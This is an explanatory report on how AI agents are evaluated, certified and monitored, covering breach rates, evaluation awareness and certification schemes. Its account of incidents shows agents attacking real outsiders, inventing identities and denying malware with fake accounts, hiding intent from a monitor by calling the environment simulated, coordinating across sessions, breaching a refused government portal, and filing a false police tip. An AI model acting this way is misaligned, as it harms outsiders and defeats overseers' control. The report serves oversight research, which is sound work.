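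To measure the most the models could do, the Institute gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. The agents worked in virtual machines separate from the Institute's other systems. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within its intended scope.

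In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project that it appeared to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to back up the denial, according to extracts from the Institute's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026). The maintainer refused the code.

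On the morning of 28 July, the Institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and nobody had been monitoring the agents' actions as they happened. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

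Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15%. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and giving instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The overall figure also combines models with very different records.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% range |
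|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to 7%, by the rule of three |

These figures don't measure how often a product fails, because customers can't buy the models in the configurations the Institute tested, and few customers ask an agent to spend a day or more breaking into a network. The result does show that the behaviour is possible, though one run would have been enough to show that. It doesn't rule out such behaviour in ordinary use, and Eurasia Review reports that several of the unintended actions Anthropic disclosed in October occurred during regular use.

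### Six runs in 141,006

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six runs, including four runs in which the models attacked the same company. That is about 1 run in 23,500, a rate almost 2,000 times lower than in the UK evaluation.

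The two rates are not comparable. Anthropic meant to run its tests without internet access and told Claude there was none, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, left a connection open. OpenAI reported that a configuration error at Irregular had also let its models reach the public internet. A useful failure rate would count only runs in which the connection was open and the agent had some reason to use it, and there were probably far fewer than 141,006 of those.

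In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. The measured rate fell to about 1 in 69 million because Anthropic had added a huge number of runs with little opportunity for this kind of breach, not because the models had become safer since July.

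A search can also miss a breach in a transcript it covers. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. UK AISI treats results from its cheating monitor as lower bounds on cheating. If a monitor catches 80% of breaches, testers need 375,000 runs without an alert to support an upper bound of 1 breach in 100,000 runs, compared with 300,000 if it catches every breach.

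A single run can also make a rare safe response look typical. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after working out that its target was real. Anthropic cautiously took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. When researchers later restarted the model from the same point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The rule of three can't account for situations missing from the tests, because its bound applies only to tasks like those tested.

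### The same models in two tests

Both organisations then built simulations of these incidents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK Institute's tests of eight models on 100 scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge, and the researchers counted how often the agent went on to attack an outsider. Anthropic used a similar method on its own models.

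| Model | UK test: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic's test: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

The gap exists partly because Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity, and because its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. A regulator with a 5% limit would still pass Opus 5 on one test and fail it on the other. A rule that sets a maximum failure rate must therefore also specify the test.

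The agents' reasons for holding back also matter. In the UK test, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse where an attack is easier, although both models had rates close to zero.

An agent's answers about an attack are a poor substitute for observing its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident with up to 16 added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged this when asked, but it attacked every time it resumed the task with all 16. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

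### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The researchers then calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

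The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. More recent models may do better. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show how often they consider during a task that it might be a test, or act on that suspicion.

Clean test results can be much weaker evidence when an agent can tell it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaches a rule in 1 of 1,000 tasks when it believes the work is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will see about one breach in 5,000 runs, and 300,000 clean runs will provide only as much evidence as 60,000 clean runs that the agent believed were real. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs can show how it behaves in real use.

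The evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), a single sentence announcing an alignment test made all 20 models less willing to start a war. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' own mentions of being tested have little effect on what they do. Both findings can be true, since telling a model the purpose of a test may influence it more than its own passing suspicion does.

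Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of its ethics, but worse if it thinks its targets are imaginary. In Anthropic's simulations, every run with a severely harmful action included some sign that the model thought the situation was fake. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced parts of the July break-in, points out that OpenAI's agents attacked real systems in the original incident even though they had recognised that they were in a test.

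This makes the apparent progress of newer models hard to interpret. In the UK simulations, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though when asked afterwards it identified that purpose 45% of the time. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often but suspected such a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had better values or were better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour was also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

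Most of these figures depend on what models write in their reasoning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report, warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might weaken. According to Eurasia Review, the Institute concluded that the foundations of today's oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

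### Different tools and longer tasks

Tests and real use would differ even if no model could recognise a test. Developers often test a model without the safeguards they include in the product, which can make the product look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic estimated that the safety filter in its coding agent's automatic mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the code-library incident. The same filter would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, apparently because those actions looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. Testers therefore can't assume that safeguards reduce risk by the same amount for every agent.

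Real users also give agents vague instructions, old passwords and jobs that can't be done. Anthropic doesn't know how often the impossible tasks and unclear permissions in its simulations arise in real use. Without that information, a developer can't use a test's failure rate to estimate how many breaches will occur among customers.

Short tests can miss breaches that happen late. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 worked on its permitted target for about 1,800 actions before it found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it. A test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have missed the attack. The UK researchers saved time by starting their agents partway through a task, with a summary of earlier work. Opus 4.8 still often ran out of room in its working memory, so its 8% attack rate might have been higher in a longer test.

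### Many agents together

Most tests cover one agent at a time, although a company may run thousands. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 would set up an unauthorised message board, and most of the others would join if they found it. A test of a single agent has a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. With 1,200 agents working at once, there is about a 70% chance that at least one sets up a board, and hundreds of agents might then break the rules together.

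Something similar happened before the Hugging Face break-in, when agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Together, the agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Testing one agent in an empty environment would not have revealed any of this.

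Some tests include groups of agents. Huang and colleagues simulated five scenarios in which several AI systems cooperate to get round a restriction. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, including a message board where other agents had supposedly left instructions, and none of its production models carried out the attack. This is mildly encouraging, but the models were only reading old notes, not working with hundreds of active agents that reply, assign tasks and pressure one another. Anthropic has said it is extending its tests to groups of agents and to tasks with thousands of steps.

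Testing agents in groups also makes the statistics harder. If 1,000 agents share a message board, they may all fail for the same reason, so the test is closer to one run than to 1,000. Ruling out a group failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 separate groups of this size, or three million agents.

### Making tests more like real use

The most obvious remedy is to make the test environment more realistic. Testers can check their progress by using a second model to look for signs that the tested model suspects a test. The scoring instructions in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) count a remark about being tested even if the tester later discards that version of the conversation, because the model may have the same suspicion in other versions without mentioning it.

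More realistic tests can be riskier, though. The live internet is the most realistic environment available, and it allowed the agents in the UK evaluation to reach real people. The Institute now plans finer controls on network access and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. These measures make the test safer but may also give the agent new clues that it is being tested.

Some clues that an agent is being tested come from the task itself. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares tests with records of the Institute's own staff using a coding agent, which helps to separate suspicion caused by an odd environment from suspicion caused by an odd task. Better simulation can fix the environment, but it can't hide that few real users would, for example, put an agent in a position to sabotage safety research.

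A developer can avoid many artificial details by taking test tasks from records of real use, which include the typing errors, missing files and contradictory requests that test writers tend to leave out. But the records contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations for which red lines exist, and none from future uses. If an older model produced the records, the model being tested may also recognize the test. Li and colleagues found that the model that produced a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. Replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect.

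Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognises it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so, and can sometimes suppress that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is the most promising remedy for evaluation awareness because it doesn't require tests to imitate the world perfectly.

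However, Hua and colleagues knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained it into the model. Test awareness that develops by itself may be harder to find, and suppressing it may also change other behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a model whose answers carry a marker when it recognises a test, so researchers can check whether their detectors are right. Outside evaluators often can't use such methods on closed models, because developers give them only the model's answers. Access to one agent's internals also doesn't show what a thousand agents would do together.

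Because each remedy leaves gaps, developers should claim only what their tests support. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit procedure that produces a restricted claim instead of a score. For the self-copying rule, the claim might read: "We ran 300 server-management scenarios 1,000 times each, for up to 12 hours per run, with a single agent and its usual harness. The monitor found no unauthorised copies. If the correlation within scenarios is 0.1 and the agent did not recognise the tests, it makes an unauthorised copy in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks of this kind."

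A regulator could approve the agent for that work and require separate evidence before the company runs it in groups or gives it longer tasks. If a service runs a million tasks a day, a bound of 1 in 1,000 still allows up to 1,000 unauthorised copies a day. The company would need physical limits on where the agent can store data and evidence gathered after release.

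## Certifying a system that keeps changing

A certificate is a statement that a product or organisation met certain requirements when somebody examined it. Regulators call the examination a conformity assessment. To certify a kettle design, a laboratory tests a few samples, and the certificate covers every kettle of that design. This works because the kettles are nearly identical and will still heat water the same way in three years.

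Copies of an AI agent are more alike than kettles from the same production line because they run the same software, but they rarely stay the same for long. An agent that passes its tests in January may have a new model by March and new tools by April. Barrett and colleagues explain that the usual engineering methods for finding hazards work best on systems that do not learn and whose accidents come from a broken part. A system that contains AI can cause harm even when every part behaves as its designers intended.

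### What changes after the assessment

A change to a system can make the evidence behind its certificate out of date while the certificate remains formally valid. Certification schemes differ, so the answers below, for a customer-service agent, are rough.

| What changes | Example | Does the certificate survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier retires the version that testers examined | Often on paper, but the results describe the old model |
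| Instructions | A new line tells the agent to keep angry customers happy | Usually, though more than the agent's tone may change |
| Tools | The agent can now pay refunds | Only if the assessment covered refunds |
| Memory | The agent stores a customer's false claim about the returns policy | Yes, and the vendor may not notice the change |
| Users | A shop in another country starts using the agent | Only for the uses and languages assessed |
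| Other agents | Customers send their own agents to bargain | Yes, even if nobody tested this |

The vendor chooses the instructions and tools, and usually knows when the model changes. But memory, users and other agents can change without any decision by the vendor, so requiring vendors to report the changes they make would miss many others.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, gave the Financial Stability Board a longer list of changes that should lead to reassessment. Its *Response to Consultation* adds higher transaction limits, a new host, more customers, a near miss and a newly discovered capability. AIUC prefers to retest only what a change affects, if the company can show that the rest is unaffected. This is easy to show for a spending limit in separate payment software but much harder for a model's behaviour, which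 can vary greatly with the harness.

Certifiers and regulators have tried four main ways to deal with systems that keep changing: certifying the company, approving changes in advance, restricting the setting in which the system operates, and repeating the tests often.

### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks who is responsible for each AI system and how the organisation assesses risks, controls changes and corrects faults. The auditor may examine a sample of systems, but the certificate covers the organisation's management and does not guarantee how a particular agent will behave.

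Independent certification bodies carry out these audits, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* sets requirements for their competence and impartiality. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. A new model version would not usually trigger an extra audit, although a change in the certified scope might. AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* describes a typical procedure from healthcare, in which the client must report such changes and the certifier decides whether to audit further.

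Some schemes cover the technology in more detail. The AI security certification from HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies data security, includes change control over models and the tools that language models use. An auditor could therefore ask who approved a new refund tool and how it was tested beforehand. But a company could follow its procedure and still approve a dangerous tool.

This approach can fail badly, as a scandal over breast implants showed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which audited and approved its quality system for making them. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers in this position had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices, although they had to act on evidence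 that a device might break the rules.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful, because any later check on an agent depends on the company keeping track of changes to the agent. A buyer should treat the certificate as evidence about the company's record-keeping and ask separately for evidence about the agent.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some future changes to a medical device at the same time as the device itself. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit power to do this. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the planned changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

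For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. Its plan could require the new version to find at least 94% of the tumours in a fresh set of scans. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise, it keeps the old version. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the company can't use a plan to give the software a new medical purpose.

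The FDA also expects manufacturers to consider how planned changes affect one another. The number of possible versions doubles with each optional change, so five changes allow 32 versions of a product. Testing each change by itself covers only six of them, including the original.

These plans would suit some changes to agents, such as adding support for another language. They are harder to write for a new model from an outside supplier, because the vendor can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet and can only specify the tests it will have to pass. The plan would then be only as good as those tests, which may miss rare breaches, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

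A plan also covers only the changes the manufacturer makes. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the tool was raising false alarms. The tool had no FDA change plan, but one would probably not have helped, because the change was in the patients rather than the software. An agent needs a second trigger for reassessment, based on its results in use.

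### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The recitals mention a new operating system or software architecture as changes that may affect compliance. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider described beforehand in its technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

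The big difference from the American approach is that the FDA reviews the plan before the product goes on sale, whereas under the EU Act no outsider has to approve it for most of the uses listed in Annex III, because providers carry out their own conformity assessment. The provider also decides whether a later change fits the plan, although the authorities can challenge that decision. The Act requires a "detailed description" of planned changes, so writing only "we may replace the model" would probably not be enough. Providers still have an incentive to write their plans as broadly as they can.

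A certificate issued by an independent body lasts at most four years for Annex III uses and five for regulated products. The provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over responsibility for the assessment.

The definition also matters for agents already on the market when the high-risk duties begin. These agents are exempt until their design changes significantly, which the recitals treat as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An exempt agent has usually had no initial assessment in which to plan for a new model, so its provider would find it hard to argue that replacing the model was a planned change. The provider would have to show that the replacement did not affect compliance.

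### Does the Act assume stable behaviour?

One argument against the Act is that its conformity assessment assumes stable behaviour and so cannot fit agents. The best support for this is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. An agent may respond differently to the same request, and its next action can depend on websites and other agents that its provider doesn't control. An AIUC auditor argues in an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance that static risk assessments are insufficient for this reason.

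The Act's text largely answers the argument. Article 15 requires a consistent level of performance, not identical behaviour. A taxi driver can take a different route every day and still be consistently safe. The Act also provides for systems that change. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, and Article 72 requires them to monitor it after release. Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification.

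The argument is stronger for particular kinds of change. The exemption for planned changes refers to systems that "continue to learn", whereas the model inside most agents stays fixed until the vendor replaces it. The general definition of substantial modification should still allow a planned replacement, because it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. But a cautious regulator could read the exemption narrowly. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and these could usefully settle the question.

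Gradual drift is harder. If an agent's memory fills with bad advice over six months, it is debatable whether anyone has made "a change" to the system. If nobody has, the provider may not need a new assessment even though the agent now behaves quite differently. The authorities would then have to rely on the duties to manage risks and monitor the system.

The Act can probably accommodate a high-risk agent with a fixed set of tools, limited memory and a good record of its changes. An agent that finds its own tools and rewrites its own instructions would be much harder to assess, because the provider could not describe the system in advance. Until the harmonised standards are ready, providers would also have to judge for themselves whether a change affects compliance.

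### A safety case for a bounded setting

Automated cars, like agents, meet situations that nobody can list in advance, so they are similarly hard to certify. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for two texts on automated driving, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News (2026) reported that Regulation No. 185 would enter into force in about a month, but by early December it had not. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, the countries concerned have six months to object. The Regulation will then take effect, on about 30 January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

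The two texts share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN regulations bind the countries that apply them, such as Japan and EU members, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country decides whether to adopt it, and one that cannot explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

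Under Regulation 185, a manufacturer gets approval for a system that does all the driving within a defined setting, such as motorways in dry weather. The manufacturer must show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Its main evidence is a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the car avoids pedestrians", into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each.

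A government approval authority reviews the safety case. The manufacturer's safety management system, which covers the vehicle from development to monitoring after sale, is also subject to audit, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. After approval, the manufacturer must report significant safety events. Tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads still contribute evidence, but session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) show that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the management system and reports from the road than on pass marks.

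This would suit agents in one respect, because a company can define the setting in which an agent works. A shop's agent might handle only orders under £200 from the past year and pass everything else to a person, much as a self-driving car hands over to its driver or stops safely when it leaves the motorway. Software must be able to detect the limits, so the shop could use "orders under £200" but not "simple complaints".

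The officials writing the driving rules have not solved the problem of updates either. In May, the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026) recorded "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for further work. In October, according to a GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summary, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system for carmakers that would let them update models without fresh approval. Regulators would instead check how the company develops, tests and changes its models. This would make frequent updates practical, but it would have the same main weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, which is that a good process can still produce a bad model.

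Some other papers from that autumn read as if they were about agents:

- Japan asked how to regulate cars in which a single AI model does everything from seeing the road to choosing what to do. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's decisions or find the cause of an accident.
- The UK found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.
- The UK and its vehicle approval agency considered approving the driving system separately from the car. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for each type of vehicle, but the supplier might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear.

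The last idea resembles certifying a language model separately from the agents built on it. AIUC argues against relying on this for banks, because assessing the model alone can't show whether a particular agent has suitable controls.

In-service reporting fails when a manufacturer omits what went wrong, as happened after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first report to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and the company later admitted filing a false report. California had approved the service under its own rules, but Regulation 185 also relies on manufacturers to report what goes wrong. The crash also showed that a manoeuvre meant to make a car safe can cause harm. In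 September 2026, the UK was still raising questions about what an automated car must do and record after such a manoeuvre.

### Short certificates and repeated tests

AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for agents, in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. According to Schellman (2026), the first outside auditor for the standard, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside firm collects the audit evidence. The tests include thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. Auditors also review the agent's code, configuration and logs.

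An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the maker of a customer-service agent, explains that AIUC also updates the standard each quarter and that certificates usually cover specific products. Certification takes roughly four to ten weeks. Although Fin has a reason to promote the scheme, it fairly describes the result as a "point-in-time assessment" and advises buyers to keep monitoring the agent.

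Quarterly tests are a big improvement on a three-year certificate, but agents can change much more often than once a quarter. If an update arrives at a random time between two tests 13 weeks apart, customers use the new version for six and a half weeks on average before the next test. A vendor that updates its agent every week would release about 12 versions between tests, and AIUC would examine none of them. AIUC itself advised the Financial Stability Board that a significant change should lead to reassessment, which would close this gap better than testing on a fixed schedule.

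The scheme's structure has drawn more criticism than its tests. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents.

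Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. This is a real incentive that most certifiers lack, but it works only for losses that the insurance covers. An insurer can limit its losses by capping payouts or excluding certain kinds of harm, neither of which makes an agent safer for the people it deals with.

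The accounting profession is nevertheless adopting the scheme. In October 2026, the American accountants' body AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. In November, the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become a fully accredited auditor after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service AI company. The AICPA's involvement may give the scheme more outside authority, but AIUC still decided whether Sensiba qualified as an auditor.

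### Accrediting the testers

CREST, a non-profit organisation for the cybersecurity industry, accredits the firms that do the testing. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that CREST launched its Security Testing of AI standard on 25 August 2026 because buyers had no recognised way to judge whether a firm had the right expertise. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* notes that firms with long experience of ordinary software may never have dealt with prompt injection. Buyers could easily confuse this standard with an accreditation that CREST (2026) introduced four weeks earlier, which covers testing firms' own use of AI.

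CREST accredits testing firms and makes no claim about any agent, so a change to an agent doesn't affect the accreditation. The same firm can test each new version, but only if the vendor asks, and even an excellent tester can report only on the version it receives.

Testers' competence matters, as Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access showed. Accreditation might reduce such mistakes if CREST checks both how well firms find weaknesses and how they isolate the agents they test.

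### Example: a new model and a refund tool

Consider an agent that answers questions for an online clothes shop. It passes its assessment on 15 January, when it can look up orders but not change them. On 1 March, the vendor moves it to a new model version. On 20 April, the vendor adds a tool that pays refunds of up to £50.

| Approach | New model version | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| Certified organisation | Certificate stays valid; the next audit may check the records | Certificate stays valid if the company's scope covers the agent |
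| Change plan | Allowed if it is in the plan and the agent passes the agreed tests | New assessment, unless the plan covered refunds |
| Safety case | Vendor repeats the tests that depend on the model | Vendor adds new risks and limits, and the authority reviews them |
| Certificate with quarterly tests | Next scheduled test on 15 April | Next scheduled test on 15 July |

This vendor could use only the schemes in the first and last rows today. The FDA and the UN rules don't cover shops, and customer service is not on the EU's high-risk list. The other two rows show what would happen if a regulator applied the same methods to ordinary agents.

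The refund tool matters more than the new model, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before. If the agent has 500 conversations about refunds each day and gets the policy wrong in one out of 200, it makes 2.5 mistakes a day. In January, each mistake was a wrong answer that an employee could correct before paying. After 20 April, each one could be a payment of up to £50. Over the 86 days until the next quarterly test, the agent could make about 215 wrong payments, worth up to £10,750. The error rate on the January certificate would still be accurate, but the certificate would not help a reader estimate what each error could now cost.

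A safety case deals with this best because it shows which claims depend on which part of the agent. The claim "the agent states the refund policy correctly in at least 199 of 200 conversations" depends on the model, so the vendor has to test it again in March. The claim "the agent can't pay out more than £500 a day" depends on payment software outside the agent's control, so it still holds when the model changes. A vendor that can base more of its claims on limits outside the model has less to retest with each new version.

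AIUC describes similar checks for refunds in its advice to the Financial Stability Board. The company restricts which tools the agent can use, limits the number or value of its payments, and records each tool use. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions. Human approval is optional, which seems reasonable for £50 refunds but not for much larger ones.

The vendor could ask for these tests before 20 April instead of waiting for July. The shop could also use its contract to require advance notice of new models and tools. As Zeltser advises, it should check which tools and model versions the audit covered. If the report refers only to "the agent", the shop can't tell whether anyone has tested the refund tool.

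## Monitoring deployed agents and reporting breaches

Tests and certificates describe an agent as it was on a particular day. After that, the company running it has to notice when it does something wrong, stop it and tell the people affected. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* sets out ten voluntary practices for this work, grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it on 16 October 2026.

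According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Companies that merely use agents can also follow the practices, as National Law Review notes, but some steps require access that only a developer has.

In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, an agent had to research public spending on medicine. The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of the agent's requests. The agent found a way in, ran commands, took internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own, according to OpenAI's account in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached medical records.

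### Control incidents and near misses

A control incident is a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaches the limits set by its task or by human oversight. Those limits can be implicit, so an action can count as an incident even if the operator never wrote down the rule it broke.

A control incident originates with an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. The same event can be both, as in Australia, where the government suffered an intrusion and OpenAI had a control incident. A control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. The agencies' other examples include an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, contacts outsiders or moves machinery without permission.

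A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. Imminent risks are fairly easy to recognise. For example, an agent tries to send a file to a forbidden address and the network blocks it. "Reasonably foreseeable" is much broader. The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so a badly configured firewall could count as a near miss before any agent has touched it. A company that recorded every such fault would struggle to find the serious ones. It could set a narrower internal rule, for example that a near miss is any attempted breach that only one control stopped.

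The furniture maker's purchasing agent can be used to test the definition of a control incident.

| Case | What the agent does | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Obeys hidden text in a supplier's e-mail and sends the customer list to a stranger | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| Unapproved route to an approved goal | Is asked for a supplier's prices, meets a login page and gets in with a password it found online | Yes |
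| Plain error | Orders 50 boxes of screws instead of 5, within its spending limit | Probably not |

In the second case, as in the Australian breach, the goal was legitimate but the agent broke an implicit limit on how to reach it. In the third, nobody asked for 50 boxes, but the agent stayed within its task and didn't bypass any controls. The answer would change if the same kind of mistake led it to delete files outside its task, because the definition applies whether or not the agent meant to break a rule.

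A false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the form and falsely suggested that it might have seen someone matching a description. Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to Anthropic's report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

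No explicit rule clearly covered the tip, so calling it a control incident depends on an implicit rule against giving false information to the police. Assuming such a rule seems reasonable, since it is hard to imagine an operator approving the tip. But a company that wanted to list fewer incidents could blame its own incomplete instructions. The police website's filter marked the tip as spam before any investigator saw it, which limited the harm. The event still wasn't a near miss, because the agent had already sent the tip.

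### Why planted instructions don't count

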